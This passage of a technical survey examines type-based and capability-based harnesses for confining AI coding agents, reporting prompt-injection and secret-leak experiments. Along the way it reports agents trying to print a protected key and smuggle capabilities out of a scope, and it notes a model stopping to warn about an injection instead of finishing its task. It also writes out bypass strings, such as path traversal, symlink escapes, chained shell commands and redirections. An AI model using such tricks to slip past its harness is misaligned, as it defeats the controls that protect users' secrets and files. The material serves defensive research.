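has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. `String` is the type of the argument, `Unit` means that there is no useful result, and `{f}` is the capture set. The compiler works out the set from the capabilities that the function's body uses. The set can be larger than necessary, but it never omits a capability that the function could use.

A function with an empty capture set has the type `String -> Unit` and is pure. It holds no capabilities, so it can't write a file, send a request or print. The double arrow in `String => Unit` permits any capture set. For any type $A$ and capabilities $f$ and $g$,

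$$A \;<:\; A^{\{f\}} \;<:\; A^{\{f,\,g\}} \;<:\; A^{\{\mathrm{any}\}},$$

where $<:$ means that a program can use a value of the type on the left wherever it needs one of the type on the right. A program can thus pass a pure function where an impure one would do, but not the reverse.

Capture sets also control how long a capability lasts. Odersky and colleagues' harness grants file access through a function with this signature, slightly simplified:

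```scala
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)(block: FileSystem^ => T): T
```

The mark `^` means that the compiler tracks the value as a capability. `requestFileSystem` creates a file-system capability, runs the caller's block of code with it, and returns the block's result, which has some type `T`. The capability is valid only until the block ends. An agent might try to keep it by returning a function that still uses it:

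```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/project") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("src/parser.py").read()
}
later()   // would read the file after the block has ended
```

The inner function's body uses `fs`, so the compiler gives the function the type `() ->{fs} String`. The block returns this function, so `T` would have to be `() ->{fs} String`. But `T` is also the type of the value that `requestFileSystem` returns, and `fs` is not in scope outside the block. No type fits, so the compiler rejects the program before it runs.

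Putting the function in a list or an outer variable doesn't help, because the type of the list or variable would have to mention `fs` too. File handles have the same restriction, since `access` returns a handle whose type captures the file system it came from. In one test run, an agent tried to return a list of handles from its block, and the compiler rejected the code for this reason. The text of a file can leave the block because a string holds no capability.

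Rust would also reject the escaping function if `fs` were a borrowed reference, but it has no equivalent of the pure function type. A Rust closure that captures nothing can still call `std::fs::write`.

Capture checking limits where a capability can go, and affine types limit how often a program can use it. Inside the block, an agent can write to the same file a thousand times. An affine approval works only once, but a program can store it and use it next week. In the repair task, the patcher needs its write access many times and should lose it when the task ends, so that access should be confined to a block. An approval to deploy should be affine, and it needs both restrictions if it must also expire when the task ends.

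### TACIT

Odersky and colleagues call their harness TACIT, for Tracked Agent Capabilities in Types. It is a tool server for the Model Context Protocol, so existing agents such as Claude Code can use it without modification. The agent sends a snippet of Scala to the server, which compiles it. If the snippet type-checks, the server runs it and returns the result. Otherwise the server returns the compiler's error messages, and the agent can try again. TACIT constrains only the actions that go through it, so an agent that also has an ordinary shell can bypass it.

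In their design, Odersky and colleagues trust the compiler, the library that hands out capabilities, the runtime and, if there is one, a local language model that may see secrets. They don't trust any text the agent reads, the cloud model's code, or the cloud model itself, which drives the agent and may be cooperating fully with an attacker. They want to stop secrets from reaching unauthorized places, including the cloud model's input, and to stop outside text from triggering actions for which the agent has no capability.

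In ordinary Scala, a hostile model could remove a capability from a type by using casts, which make the compiler treat a value as having a different type, or reflection, which lets a program find and call methods by name while it runs. TACIT therefore compiles the model's code in safe mode, a subset of Scala that bans unchecked casts, reflection and the annotations that turn checks off. Safe-mode code can use global objects and functions only if they are safe themselves, so there is no equivalent of `std::fs::write`, and even printing needs a capability. Safe mode still permits exceptions, because errors such as division by zero can happen almost anywhere. An exception could carry secret data, so TACIT catches it at run time and turns it into an ordinary failure value.

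Secrets have an additional wrapper. When the agent's code reads a file from a directory that the user has marked as classified, it gets a `Classified[String]` instead of a string. The agent has no method for taking the string out, but it can use `map`:

```scala
trait Classified[+T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The single arrow requires `op` to be pure. An agent can count the words in a secret report, for example, and the count stays in the wrapper. One agent tried to print a key from inside `map`:

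```scala
githubKey.map { key => println(s"GitHub API Key: $key") }
```

`println` uses the capability for input and output, so the function's capture set isn't empty and the compiler rejected the snippet. A sandbox would probably not catch this kind of leak, because the agent is allowed to read the file and to send its results to the cloud model, and the harm comes from combining the two.

When the agent prints a classified value, the user sees the content on their terminal, while the agent gets only `Classified(****)`. If a task needs a language model to read the secret text, the agent can pass the wrapped text to the trusted local model, which returns a wrapped answer.

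File paths still need a run-time check. The agent can pass any string to `access`, and the library throws an exception if the path is outside the root. The library also checks host names and command names against lists of permitted ones. In TACIT's interface, the agent's own code supplies the root and these lists when it requests access. The type checker ensures that the agent gets access only through such a request and that the access ends with the block, but the library has to enforce any limit on what the agent may request. The types also don't restrict what a permitted command does once it starts.

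### What the TACIT experiments measured

To test for leaks, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a sample Scala project whose `secret` directory held API keys, a database and classified documents. They combined 12 user tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user's own prompt was malicious, with five asking for secrets directly and six using a pretext such as an emergency password change. They ran all 131 trials with two models, once with the secrets in the `Classified` wrapper and once with them as plain strings.

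| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified | Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain | MiniMax M2.5, classified | MiniMax M2.5, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak, 120 injection trials | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
| No leak, 11 malicious prompts | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 27.3% |
| No leak, all 131 trials | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 91.6% |
| User tasks completed | 99.2% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The totals for plain strings look better than they should, because injection trials make up most of them. MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 trials with malicious prompts. The 100 percent in classified mode follows almost directly from the design, since the agent never has the secret text and so can't repeat it. The trials do show that the implementation has no obvious hole. But zero leaks in 131 trials is still compatible with a leak rate of about 2 percent, so the case for the guarantee depends more on the type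 rules than on this count.

The completion rates are more informative, because the wrapper could easily have made the agents useless. It didn't, and Sonnet even completed more tasks with the wrapper than with plain strings. Odersky and colleagues suspect that this increase is an artifact of their setup. With plain strings, Sonnet often ran out of time or turns, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

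They also tested TACIT on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. They ran 963 attack trials on each of two models, across banking, workplace, Slack and travel tasks. None succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and one succeeded against o4-mini. In that trial, the user asked the agent to book hotel A, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for hotel B in hotel A's reviews. The agent booked hotel A but quoted the reviews to the user, and the benchmark counted the appearance of hotel B's name as a successful attack. Odersky and colleagues blame the benchmark's string matching, since their policy lets public reviews reach the user. Their explanation seems fair, although the attacker's recommendation did reach the user.

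It's less clear that capture checking produced this result. In these runs, the model was advised to keep functions passed to `map` pure "when possible" and to be careful about where it put side effects. The tools that send money and email therefore seem not to have counted as capabilities. If so, the protection came mainly from hiding the injected text from the agent's model.

In some tests, TACIT completed considerably fewer tasks than CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks at run time where each piece of data came from, although Odersky and colleagues describe their completion rates as comparable. With o4-mini, TACIT completed 53 percent of the workplace tasks against CaMeL's 81 percent, and 48 percent of the Slack tasks against 69 percent. With Gemini on the travel tasks, TACIT completed 64 percent against CaMeL's 1 percent.

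Odersky and colleagues used $\tau^2$-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark $\tau$-bench, to test whether writing typed code makes agents worse at ordinary work. Three models attempted the airline and retail tasks, with ten runs per task. Agents that wrote Scala solved between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points more tasks than agents with ordinary tool calls. They attribute this to clearer return types and to the compiler's feedback. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7 percent with TACIT and 43.3 percent without it, a difference of five bugs.

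The models rarely had trouble with the compiler. On $\tau^2$-bench, between 0.3 and 7.9 percent of snippets needed a retry, depending on the model and domain, and these usually passed after one or two more attempts. Typical errors, such as forgetting that a dollar sign has a special meaning in Scala strings, were unrelated to security. But the customer-service functions in this test, such as `cancelReservation(reservationId: String)`, take no capability as an argument. The benchmark therefore shows that models can write typed Scala, but provides little evidence of how well they manage capabilities.

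### Language-based agent control

TACIT checks the agent's snippets, while the rest of the agent can be in any language. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) puts the harness and the model's code in the same typed program. It uses Haskell, where a function's type shows whether it can have side effects. In the ELBA implementation, the developer calls a function `agent` with a prompt and a set of available definitions, and the type that the surrounding code expects limits what the model may write.

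If a developer builds a calculator and expects an `Int`, the model's program can have no side effects. If a user asks the calculator to delete all files on the server and then compute a factorial, the model might write a program that calls `rm -rf /`. That program has an input/output type instead of `Int`, so ELBA rejects it without running it.

In a larger example, an agent compiles a bibliography whose entries must all come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that fetches an entry returns a `Trusted Bib`, and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts only that type. The library keeps the constructor of `Trusted` private, so the agent can sort and filter entries but can't invent one. The agent also can't use Haskell's general `writeFile`, because the developer expects a program of type `BibIO ()`, which allows only the bibliography library's effects.

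Zhou and colleagues handle files with tokens of type `Path`. Code that tries to read `"/etc/passwd"` doesn't compile, because a string is not a `Path`. The agent can derive a new token from one it already has by adding a relative path. The library resolves that path at run time, follows any symbolic links, and fails if the result is outside the original directory.

ELBA controls the flow of information with LIO, an older Haskell library that labels data. When the agent's program reads a web page, LIO marks the whole computation as influenced by that page. If the program then tries an action, such as writing to the user, that requires more trustworthy input, LIO raises an error. This tracking and checking happens at run time, while the type checker ensures that the model's code can't bypass LIO.

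Zhou and colleagues tested this on the Slack part of AgentDojo, where 21 user tasks and 5 attacks give 105 combinations. All four models resisted every attack even without a policy, so the standard test couldn't show whether the policy helped. They then simulated the worst case by replacing a sub-agent's entire prompt with any text it received that contained an attack, so that the sub-agent followed the attacker's instructions directly. Without a policy, between 114 and 310 of 735 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the policy, none did. These results include a correction by Zhou and colleagues, who checked by hand and found 29 runs across the experiment that the benchmark had wrongly scored as violations.

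The policy also blocked legitimate work. The share of tasks that the agents completed under attack fell from 67–76 percent to 40–48 percent. Zhou and colleagues argue that a strict policy can still serve as a filter, so a person only has to approve the actions it blocks. That would reduce the number of approvals, but with these figures there would still be many.

### LACUNA and Bastion

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as TACIT, moves the check into a running program. The developer writes `agent[T](task)` wherever the program needs a value of type `T`. When execution reaches that point, the model writes code to produce the value, and the compiler checks the code as though the developer had written it there. The code can use the variables and functions in scope at that point, and it can call `agent` again for parts of the task.

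The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model writes two lines of code when an account balance is 100. The first subtracts 50, and the second returns a string where the program needs a number. In Python, the subtraction would take effect before the second line caused an error. LACUNA rejects both lines, so the balance stays at 100. Code that passes the check can still fail halfway through for other reasons, such as a lost network connection, leaving its earlier effects in place.

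Ordinary type checking in LACUNA limits the form of an action but not what the action has authority to do. The developer has to turn on capture checking to restrict which capabilities the model's code can use, and safe mode to stop that code from using reflection or starting other programs directly. With both on, the variables in scope act as the agent's list of permissions.

Typed code appears to reduce performance more in Zhao and colleagues' results than in the TACIT experiments. On 392 tasks from $\tau^2$-bench, their agent solved 76 percent with DeepSeek V4 Flash, while an agent with ordinary tool calls solved 90 percent. They describe this as "on par", which is hard to accept for a gap of 14 points. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 29 and 33 percent. The compiler rejected 22 percent of DeepSeek's code on the retail tasks and 89 percent of Gemini's on the telecom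 tasks. LACUNA requires more of a model than TACIT does, because the model has to write the agent's control flow as well as its actions. Its results suggest that the effect of typed code on performance depends a lot on the model and on how much of the program it has to write.

*Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads* (Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy, 2024) proposed an earlier and more ambitious design, an operating system for AI agents called Bastion. It uses F\*, a language whose types can express logical properties that the compiler checks by proof. A capability in Bastion is a module that offers a fixed set of commands. One example offers `readfile` and `writefile`, with a list of directories the agent may read and a list of those it may also write to. The agent can combine these commands freely but can't see how the module implements them, so it has no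 other way to access the file system.

In Bastion, a policy selects a capability for each agent and task. Omar and colleagues suggest having a second AI remove any permissions the task doesn't need. The policy subtracts that AI's choices from the baseline list, so a bad choice can only take permissions away. People could also prove that a module's implementation stays within the listed directories, which neither TACIT nor ELBA attempts. Omar and colleagues presented Bastion as a plan and reported no experiments.

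The designs leave different checks to run time:

| System | Code that the compiler checks | What the types restrict | What remains for run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapScope | The harness only | Nothing about the agent's calls | Class, path and command at every call |
| TACIT | Each snippet that the agent sends | Capabilities, how long they last, what code can do with secrets | Paths, hosts, command names, exceptions |
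| ELBA | The harness and the model's programs | Side effects, values with hidden constructors | Paths, information-flow labels |
| LACUNA | The host program and each piece that the model adds | Names and result types; capabilities if the developer turns on capture checking | Time, cost, depth of nested calls |
| Bastion (proposed) | The agent's commands and the proofs about each module | Available commands | Monitoring where a capability needs it |

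### Objections and replies

TACIT and the capability checks in LACUNA depend on unfinished compiler features. Capture checking is still experimental, and according to *Safe Scala*, an introductory post on the software company VirtusLab's blog, safe mode is available only in nightly builds of the compiler. Odersky and colleagues cite machine-checked proofs that the core rules of capture checking are sound, but they acknowledge that safe mode as a whole still needs a soundness argument. VirtusLab's statement that a program is "guaranteed to execute safely" once it compiles therefore goes further than the proofs. Odersky and colleagues recommend a sandbox as a second layer, partly to contain bugs in the runtime.

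Another objection is that advanced type systems burden programmers. When Karp (2026), in *Scala 3 capabilities*, brought TACIT to a mailing list for capability researchers, one participant warned that the error messages of such systems can be incomprehensible. Mark Miller, who wrote *Robust Composition*, agreed that these systems are hard to use. But he replied that someone has to reason about a program before it runs to know its security properties, and that types have been the least painful reliable way to do that. He said TypeScript gave up soundness, the guarantee that the checker never approves a program that breaks its rules, to make programmers' lives easier, and that this is the wrong trade-off for security.

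With agents, most of this burden falls on the model, which reads the error messages and tries again. Scala also reduces the burden by passing capabilities to functions implicitly, so the model's code seldom has to mention them. People are still responsible for the library. Odersky and colleagues put TACIT's reusable part at about 1,000 lines, and the typed interface for each customer-service domain at a few hundred. Only the reusable part requires expertise in capture checking. They also suggest that agents could draft the interfaces for people to review. That review is important because an interface that omits a capability from a function's type makes a dangerous function look harmless.

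The type system's safety guarantee also depends on trusting some library code. In TACIT, a programmer can mark a module `@assumeSafe`, which exempts it from safe mode's restrictions. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a cache that stores earlier results in a variable. This is a side effect, but a harmless one if the cache only ever returns what the original function would have returned. The compiler doesn't check this, and an error could undermine the guarantee for all code that uses the module. The function that calls the trusted local model relies on a similar assumption. It is typed as having no side effects, but it is only safe if the service behind it doesn't keep the text and reuse it in later answers.

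Odersky and colleagues reply that such modules can be verified by hand or by formal proof, as other researchers have shown for the similar boundary in Rust. Zhou and colleagues reduce the problem by reusing LIO, whose developers have already published proofs about it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) go furthest in *The LLMbda Calculus*, where they use Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to write the interpreter that runs the agent and calls the model, and prove their information-flow guarantees about that interpreter. In the agents they model, however, each sensitive tool can make its own label check at run time, and a tool with the wrong check could still leak secrets.

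## Hierarchical scopes and how to tell which is narrower

TACIT, ELBA and CapScope all leave file paths to run-time checks. For each call, the harness must check whether the path falls within a scope such as `src/**`. When an orchestrator passes part of its access to a sub-agent, the harness must also compare two scopes to confirm that the sub-agent's is no broader. Comparing scopes is harder because the result must hold for every argument the sub-agent might supply.

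### Scopes as predicates

Bouras and colleagues define a scope as a predicate, a function $\varphi$ that takes the arguments of an action and returns true or false. A capability covers a call if the class of action matches and $\varphi$ returns true for the call's arguments. A child scope $\varphi'$ is no broader than its parent $\varphi$ if

$$\forall a.\ \varphi'(a) \Rightarrow \varphi(a).$$

A child scope is narrower than its parent if the parent accepts every argument $a$ that the child accepts. For example, `src/parser.py` is narrower than `src/**`. One argument that the child accepts and the parent rejects is enough to show that the child is not narrower. Scopes that are written differently can accept the same arguments. In Claude Code's permission settings, the rules `Bash` and `Bash(*)` both match every shell command, according to Anthropic's documentation.

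When two limits apply at once, such as a company's policy and a user's grant, the agent may do only what both allow. The combined scope is therefore the intersection $\varphi_1(a) \wedge \varphi_2(a)$, which is never broader than either.

Many scopes limit more than one thing. A scope for a payment tool might restrict the account $r$, the action $k$ and the amount $n$:

$$\varphi(r, k, n) = \varphi_R(r) \wedge \varphi_K(k) \wedge \varphi_N(n).$$

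A child grant is no broader than its parent if it is no broader in each dimension. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) compares grants this way across purposes, data labels, operations and sinks (the places where data can go). In the paper's example, an orchestrator that summarizes a confidential contract may read, transform, transmit and delegate, and may send data to the sinks `user.response` and `internal`. It can let a formatting agent transform data and transmit it only to `user.response`. If the request adds `external.webhook` to the formatter's sinks, the check fails, however narrow the other dimensions are.

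*Bounded Agents* (2026) defines scopes that list the resources, types of action and classes of data an agent may use, and also pairs of actions it may not combine, such as reading private records and sending email. The intersection of two scopes permits only what both permit and prohibits every pair that either prohibits. To enforce a prohibited pair, a harness has to know what the agent did earlier. A total budget also requires information beyond the current call. A maximum of 20 dollars per payment is a predicate on one call's arguments, but a maximum of 20 dollars overall depends on the other payments. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for agent systems, therefore compares scopes as sets but adds up the budgets of sub-agents that run at the same time.

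Separate dimensions can also create authority by accident. In the repair task, the orchestrator may read `project/**` and write to `src/**`. If a programmer merges these into one record with the resources {`project/**`, `src/**`} and the actions {read, write}, the record also permits writing anywhere in the project. The two capabilities have to stay separate, as they do in CapScope, where any capability a sub-agent requests must fit within a single capability available to it. This rule is safe but occasionally too strict. For payments, it would refuse a request for 5 to 15 dollars from an agent with one capability for 0 to 10 dollars and another for 10 to 20, even though together they cover every amount in the request.

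### Containment tests and their cost

How hard it is to compare two scopes depends on the language in which people write them.

| Form of scope | The child is no broader if | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Set of strings | each of its strings is in the parent's set | One lookup per string |
| Numeric range | its minimum is no lower and its maximum no higher | Two comparisons |
| Path prefix | its path starts with all of the parent's components | One pass along the path |
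| Domain with its subdomains | its name ends with all of the parent's labels | One pass, from the right |
| Slash-separated purpose | it equals the parent's purpose or continues it after a slash | One pass |
| Command prefixes | each of its argument lists starts with one of the parent's | Every child list against every parent list |
| Regular expression | the parent matches every string that it matches | PSPACE-complete |
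| JSON Schema | the parent accepts every value that it accepts | EXPTIME-complete |
| Arbitrary program | the parent returns true whenever it does | Undecidable |

The first six forms are also easy to intersect. Two path prefixes overlap only if one extends the other, and their intersection is then the longer prefix. The same rule applies to domains and purposes. The intersection of two ranges runs from the larger minimum to the smaller maximum.

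Domain names are a common source of mistakes because their hierarchy runs from right to left. `api.example.com` belongs to `example.com`, but `example.com.attacker.net` belongs to whoever owns `attacker.net`. `notexample.com` ends with the right characters but is a different domain, so the test has to compare whole labels, the parts between the dots. Similarly, the DelegateGuard purpose `contract.summarize/format` falls within `contract.summarize` because a slash follows the shared prefix, while `contract.summarize-all` does not.

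Regular expressions are much harder to compare. Containment is PSPACE-complete (*Complexity of conjunctive regular path query homomorphisms*, 2023), so it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and every known method can take exponential time. The usual method searches for a string that the child matches and the parent doesn't. It generally converts the parent's pattern into a machine that is in exactly one state at a time, in order to recognize the strings the parent doesn't match. For the short pattern `.*a.{19}`, which requires an `a` twenty characters from the end, that machine needs more than a million states. Most handwritten patterns are much easier, but restricting the syntax doesn't reliably remove the problem. Kilpeläinen (2011) proves in *Inclusion of Unambiguous #REs is NP-Hard* that containment stays hard for expressions with repetition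 counts even if they are unambiguous, which roughly means that each character of the input can match only one position in the expression.

Developers use JSON Schema to declare what arguments a tool accepts, so it is a natural choice for expressing scopes on tool calls. *JSON Schema Inclusion through Refutational Normalization* (Baazizi, Ghelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that deciding whether one schema contains another is EXPTIME-complete for schemas without the keyword that requires list items to be distinct, so the worst cases need exponential time. Earlier tools were either fast but unable to prove some true containments, or complete but often too slow to finish. The paper's algorithm looks for a value that satisfies the child schema and violates the parent schema, but it follows the steps of the fast method wherever those suffice.

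If scopes can be arbitrary programs, no algorithm can always tell whether one is narrower than another, even if each program is easy to run. Take any program $M$. Let the parent scope accept a number $n$ if $M$ is still running after $n$ steps, and let the child scope accept every number. The harness can check any $n$ against the parent by running $M$ for $n$ steps. But the child is no broader than the parent exactly when $M$ never stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every $M$.

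A harness can still use a scope language whose scopes are hard to compare if it treats "unknown" as "no". It will then refuse some valid requests, which is inconvenient but safer than accepting an invalid one and giving away authority. The comparison also needs a time limit, because a model that proposes scopes for its sub-agents could submit a pattern that takes hours to check.

### How simple comparisons go wrong

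Even a path prefix is only easy to compare once the harness has the real path. Each of these Python expressions is true:

```python
"src-old/parser.py".startswith("src")
"src/../.env".startswith("src/")
"src/config/id_rsa".startswith("src/")    # src/config is a link to ~/.ssh
"pytest && curl attacker.example".startswith("pytest")
```

The first accepts a different directory whose name starts with the same letters. In the second, `..` means the directory above, so the path leads out of `src` to a file that often contains passwords. The third passes through a symbolic link, a file-system entry that redirects to another location, and reaches the developer's private keys. The last is a shell command that runs the tests and then contacts an attacker's server.

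CapScope uses these predicates instead:

$$\varphi_{\text{path}}(p) = \mathit{within}(\mathit{canon}(p),\, \pi) \qquad\qquad \varphi_{\text{exec}}(s) = \mathit{allowed}_A(\mathit{parse}(s))$$

The function *canon* canonicalizes a path by resolving every `..` and symbolic link to find the file's actual location. *within* then tests whether that location is the permitted directory $\pi$ or lies below it. If the project is in `/home/dev/project`, *canon* turns `src/../.env` into `/home/dev/project/.env`, which is not below `/home/dev/project/src`. `src-old` fails because *within* compares whole components. The link fails because *canon* returns a path in `/home/dev/.ssh`. Testing the prefix before resolving the path would let the second and third examples through.

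Another process could still replace a directory with a symbolic link after the check but before the tool opens the file. In the repair task, `pytest` runs code that the patcher wrote, and that code could do this. Checking the path and opening the file in one step is safer. Linux's `openat2` system call can open a file and refuse any path that leaves a given directory.

For commands, *parse* splits the string into separate commands where the shell would and returns a list of arguments for each. *allowed* requires every command either to start with an argument list in the permitted set $A$ or to run a program for reading and navigation, such as `ls`. The last example becomes `pytest` and `curl attacker.example`, and the second command fails this check. *parse* also rejects command substitution, as in `pytest $(cmd)`, where the shell runs `cmd` to produce the argument.

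According to OpenAI's documentation, its coding agent Codex uses a similar method. Codex compares argument lists. It also splits a script such as `git add . && rm -rf /` into separate commands before applying the user's rules, but only if the script consists of plain words joined by a few simple operators. It doesn't split a script that contains a variable or a wildcard, which makes sense because the shell could replace either with other text when it runs the script.

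CapScope's command check has two notable gaps. Because *parse* removes redirections, `ls > src/parser.py` counts as `ls`, even though the shell overwrites the source file with a directory listing. An agent with no write capability could therefore damage files. `grep` and `find` count as reading and navigation, but they can inspect files outside the directories covered by the agent's read capability. Bouras and colleagues leave both problems to a sandbox around the process.

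### What the arguments mean to the tool

A correct comparison of arguments limits an agent only if the arguments mean what the scope's author thought they meant. The seemingly harmless command prefix `pytest` also covers `pytest --basetemp=src`. The `--basetemp` option names a directory for temporary files, and pytest deletes that directory first if it exists. CapScope's test correctly finds that this command starts with `pytest`, but whoever granted the prefix probably didn't intend to allow deleting the source code.

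A general-purpose library can't determine which of two scopes is narrower. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* gives the example that "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records". Nothing in the two strings shows this, so each application has to define how its scopes compare. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for delegated authority, also leaves the general ordering of scopes to each domain.

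Tools also change after the user has approved them. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) studied this in servers for the Model Context Protocol, which publish a name, a description and a JSON Schema for each tool. In version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, a server that gives agents access to a computer, the tool `execute_command` accepted a command and a timeout and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 also accepted `shell`, with any string as its value. All old calls still worked, so by the usual standard the update was compatible. But if a user had limited the `command` argument with one shell in mind, that limit no longer determined what would run, because the agent could now choose the program that interprets the command.

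Let $[S]$ be the set of calls that a schema $S$ accepts, and $S'$ the schema after an update. The update is compatible if $[S] \subseteq [S']$, so that no old call breaks. Ameur and colleagues call it non-amplifying if

$$\pi_K[S'] \subseteq \pi_K[S],$$

where $K$ is the set of arguments that carry authority and $\pi_K$ keeps only their values from each call. The two conditions point in opposite directions, because compatibility preserves what was possible and non-amplification forbids anything new. If a call omits an argument, SchemaCaps uses the declared default, or a special value $\bot$ that means the server decides. Before the Desktop Commander update, `shell` could only be $\bot$. Afterwards it could be any string.

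SchemaCaps can't always check each argument separately. For example, a schema might require either `id` or `full_path`, and an update might make both optional. Each argument could already be absent when the other was present, so neither gains a new possible value. But the update also allows both to be absent at once, which lets the server pick the target. When a schema relates arguments in this way, SchemaCaps stops the comparison and asks the user. It also suspends the tool and asks whenever an update might give an argument new values. By default, it treats every argument as carrying authority, so a malicious server gains nothing by giving an argument an innocent-sounding name.

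Ameur and colleagues applied this rule to 604 releases of 39 public servers, from January 2025 to September 2026. They found 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema changed between two successive releases. Of these, 580 were compatible, and 412 of the compatible changes widened what the tool accepted. The alternatives they considered differ in how often they would interrupt the user:

| When the client asks for approval again | Requests | Compatible widenings accepted silently |
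|---|---|---|
| After any change to the tool's definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| After any change to the input schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| After a change that breaks old calls | 617 | 412 |
| SchemaCaps | 645 | 0 |

The last zero follows from the design, because the researchers identified the 412 widenings with the same criterion that SchemaCaps uses. Many of those widenings are probably harmless, such as a new argument for the number of results per page. The researchers labelled arguments by hand and confirmed at least 76 compatible changes that added or widened an argument with real authority. Such changes were concentrated in a few servers. The study therefore shows that compatible updates do widen grants, but not how common this is across all servers. Ameur and colleagues also didn't measure how many of the 645 requests a user would find pointless, and they acknowledge that so many requests would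 still encourage people to approve without reading.

A separate test on artificial schemas exposed errors in the rule. Of 600 changes, 330 widened authority, and an earlier version of SchemaCaps silently accepted 27 of them. In 24 cases, an update had removed an argument that was required or had a default, which lets the server choose the value even though it looks like a reduction. The corrected version accepted none of the 330, and none of 333 in a second set. SchemaCaps builds on an existing containment checker, jsonsubschema, which also gave false approvals, so SchemaCaps follows each approval with a short random search for counterexamples. Ameur and colleagues justify this caution partly by describing JSON Schema containment as undecidable in general, but Baazizi and colleagues' results show that it is decidable, though sometimes very slow to check, for the versions of JSON Schema they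 cover.

Current software seems to have no comparable check. Ameur and colleagues examined eight products that connect to or scan such servers, and none of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked for approval again because a schema had widened. VS Code, for instance, ties an approval to the tool's name, so it remains valid after the schema widens. Checking schemas would not solve the whole problem, because a server can change what a tool does without changing its schema.

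### Simple and expressive scopes

Scopes are easiest to compare when they are plain labels. *Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) describes a system of signed tokens that machines can check offline. Each scope is a list of labels separated by spaces. If one agent passes access to a second, which passes it to a third, the third agent's scope contains only the labels that appear at every step. Two machines with the same tokens always compute the same result. Vouchsafe never combines labels from separate delegation chains, so one chain that permits reading and another that permits writing don't satisfy a request for both.

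The drawback is that labels have no internal structure. `write-src` and `write-src/parser.py` are different strings, so an agent with the first can't derive the second. To give the patcher access to one file, the original grant would have to include a label for that file, and a project with a thousand files would need a thousand labels for writing alone. Kuri acknowledges that numeric limits and permissions with parameters fit this scheme poorly. Some program also still has to check paths to work out which files `write-src` covers, and it can mishandle `..` and symbolic links in all the ways described above.

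CapScope's definition of a scope allows any predicate, but its implementation stores each scope as either a path prefix or a list of command prefixes, so the harness can always compare two scopes. These forms can narrow access from a directory to a file. They can't express "`pytest` with no options" or "all Python files except the tests", so whoever writes the grant must either permit too much or block useful work.

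For a coding agent, this seems a reasonable default, because a person can understand the scopes and the comparison is short enough to test thoroughly. A more precise limit is still possible without a more powerful comparison. The harness can keep the parent's scope and add a condition $\psi$:

$$\varphi'(a) = \varphi(a) \wedge \psi(a).$$

The result is no broader than $\varphi$ whatever $\psi$ contains, so $\psi$ can be a regular expression or even a short program with a time limit. The patcher could keep the prefix `src/**` and add a rule that file names must end in `.py`. Some signed tokens narrow authority this way. After several delegations, though, the harness has to evaluate every accumulated condition on each call, and a reviewer may find it hard to tell what the last agent can still do. The conditions may even contradict each other, leaving the agent with a capability that permits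 nothing. A program can quickly detect a contradiction between two regular expressions, but detecting one in a long chain of them can be as hard as comparing the scopes would have been.

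## Delegation that cannot widen authority

When an orchestrator passes a capability to a sub-agent, the harness has to compare all of the new capability's terms with the original's, not just the scope. Even with a narrow scope, the new capability could add authority if it permitted a different kind of action, lasted longer, or could be passed down a longer chain of agents.

### The rule and its proof

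Let a capability be $c = (e, \varphi, t, d)$, where $e$ is its class, $\varphi$ its scope, $t$ its expiry time and $d$ its remaining delegation depth, the number of further hops it can make from one agent to the next. The holder may create a capability $c' = (e', \varphi', t', d')$ for another agent only if

$$e' = e, \qquad \forall a.\ \varphi'(a) \Rightarrow \varphi(a), \qquad t' \le t, \qquad 0 \le d' < d.$$

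An orchestrator that holds a capability to write to `src/**` until 15:00 with depth 2 can derive one to write to `src/parser.py` until 14:30 with depth 1. It can't derive a capability to read that file, because reading and writing are different classes, even though many people think of reading as the lesser power. If the depth is 0, no $d'$ satisfies the last condition, so the holder can't pass the capability on.

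Published versions of the rule differ in what they compare. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* compares permissions, scope, remaining budget and end time. Tran-Truong and colleagues include depth and leave out expiry, which they say others can add. *Mandato* (2026), a system of signed mandates for agents, adds that if the original mandate requires a human to confirm each action, no mandate derived from it can make those actions automatic. Surapani and colleagues caution that narrowing at each hop is still a design intuition found in a few early papers, not a settled consensus.

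The rule compares only a child with its parent, but induction extends it to chains of any length. A capability $c$ permits a call if the call has class $e$, $\varphi$ accepts its arguments, and the time is no later than $t$. If each capability in a chain $c_0, c_1, \dots, c_n$ follows from the previous one by the rule, then $c_0$ permits every call that $c_n$ permits.

For $n = 0$ there is nothing to prove. Suppose that the claim holds for $n$ delegations and that the holder of $c_n$ creates $c_{n+1}$. Take any call that $c_{n+1}$ permits. The call's class is also the class of $c_n$. The scope $\varphi_{n+1}$ accepts the call's arguments, so $\varphi_n$ does too. The time of the call is no later than $t_{n+1}$, and therefore no later than $t_n$. So $c_n$ permits the call, and by the induction hypothesis $c_0$ permits it as well.

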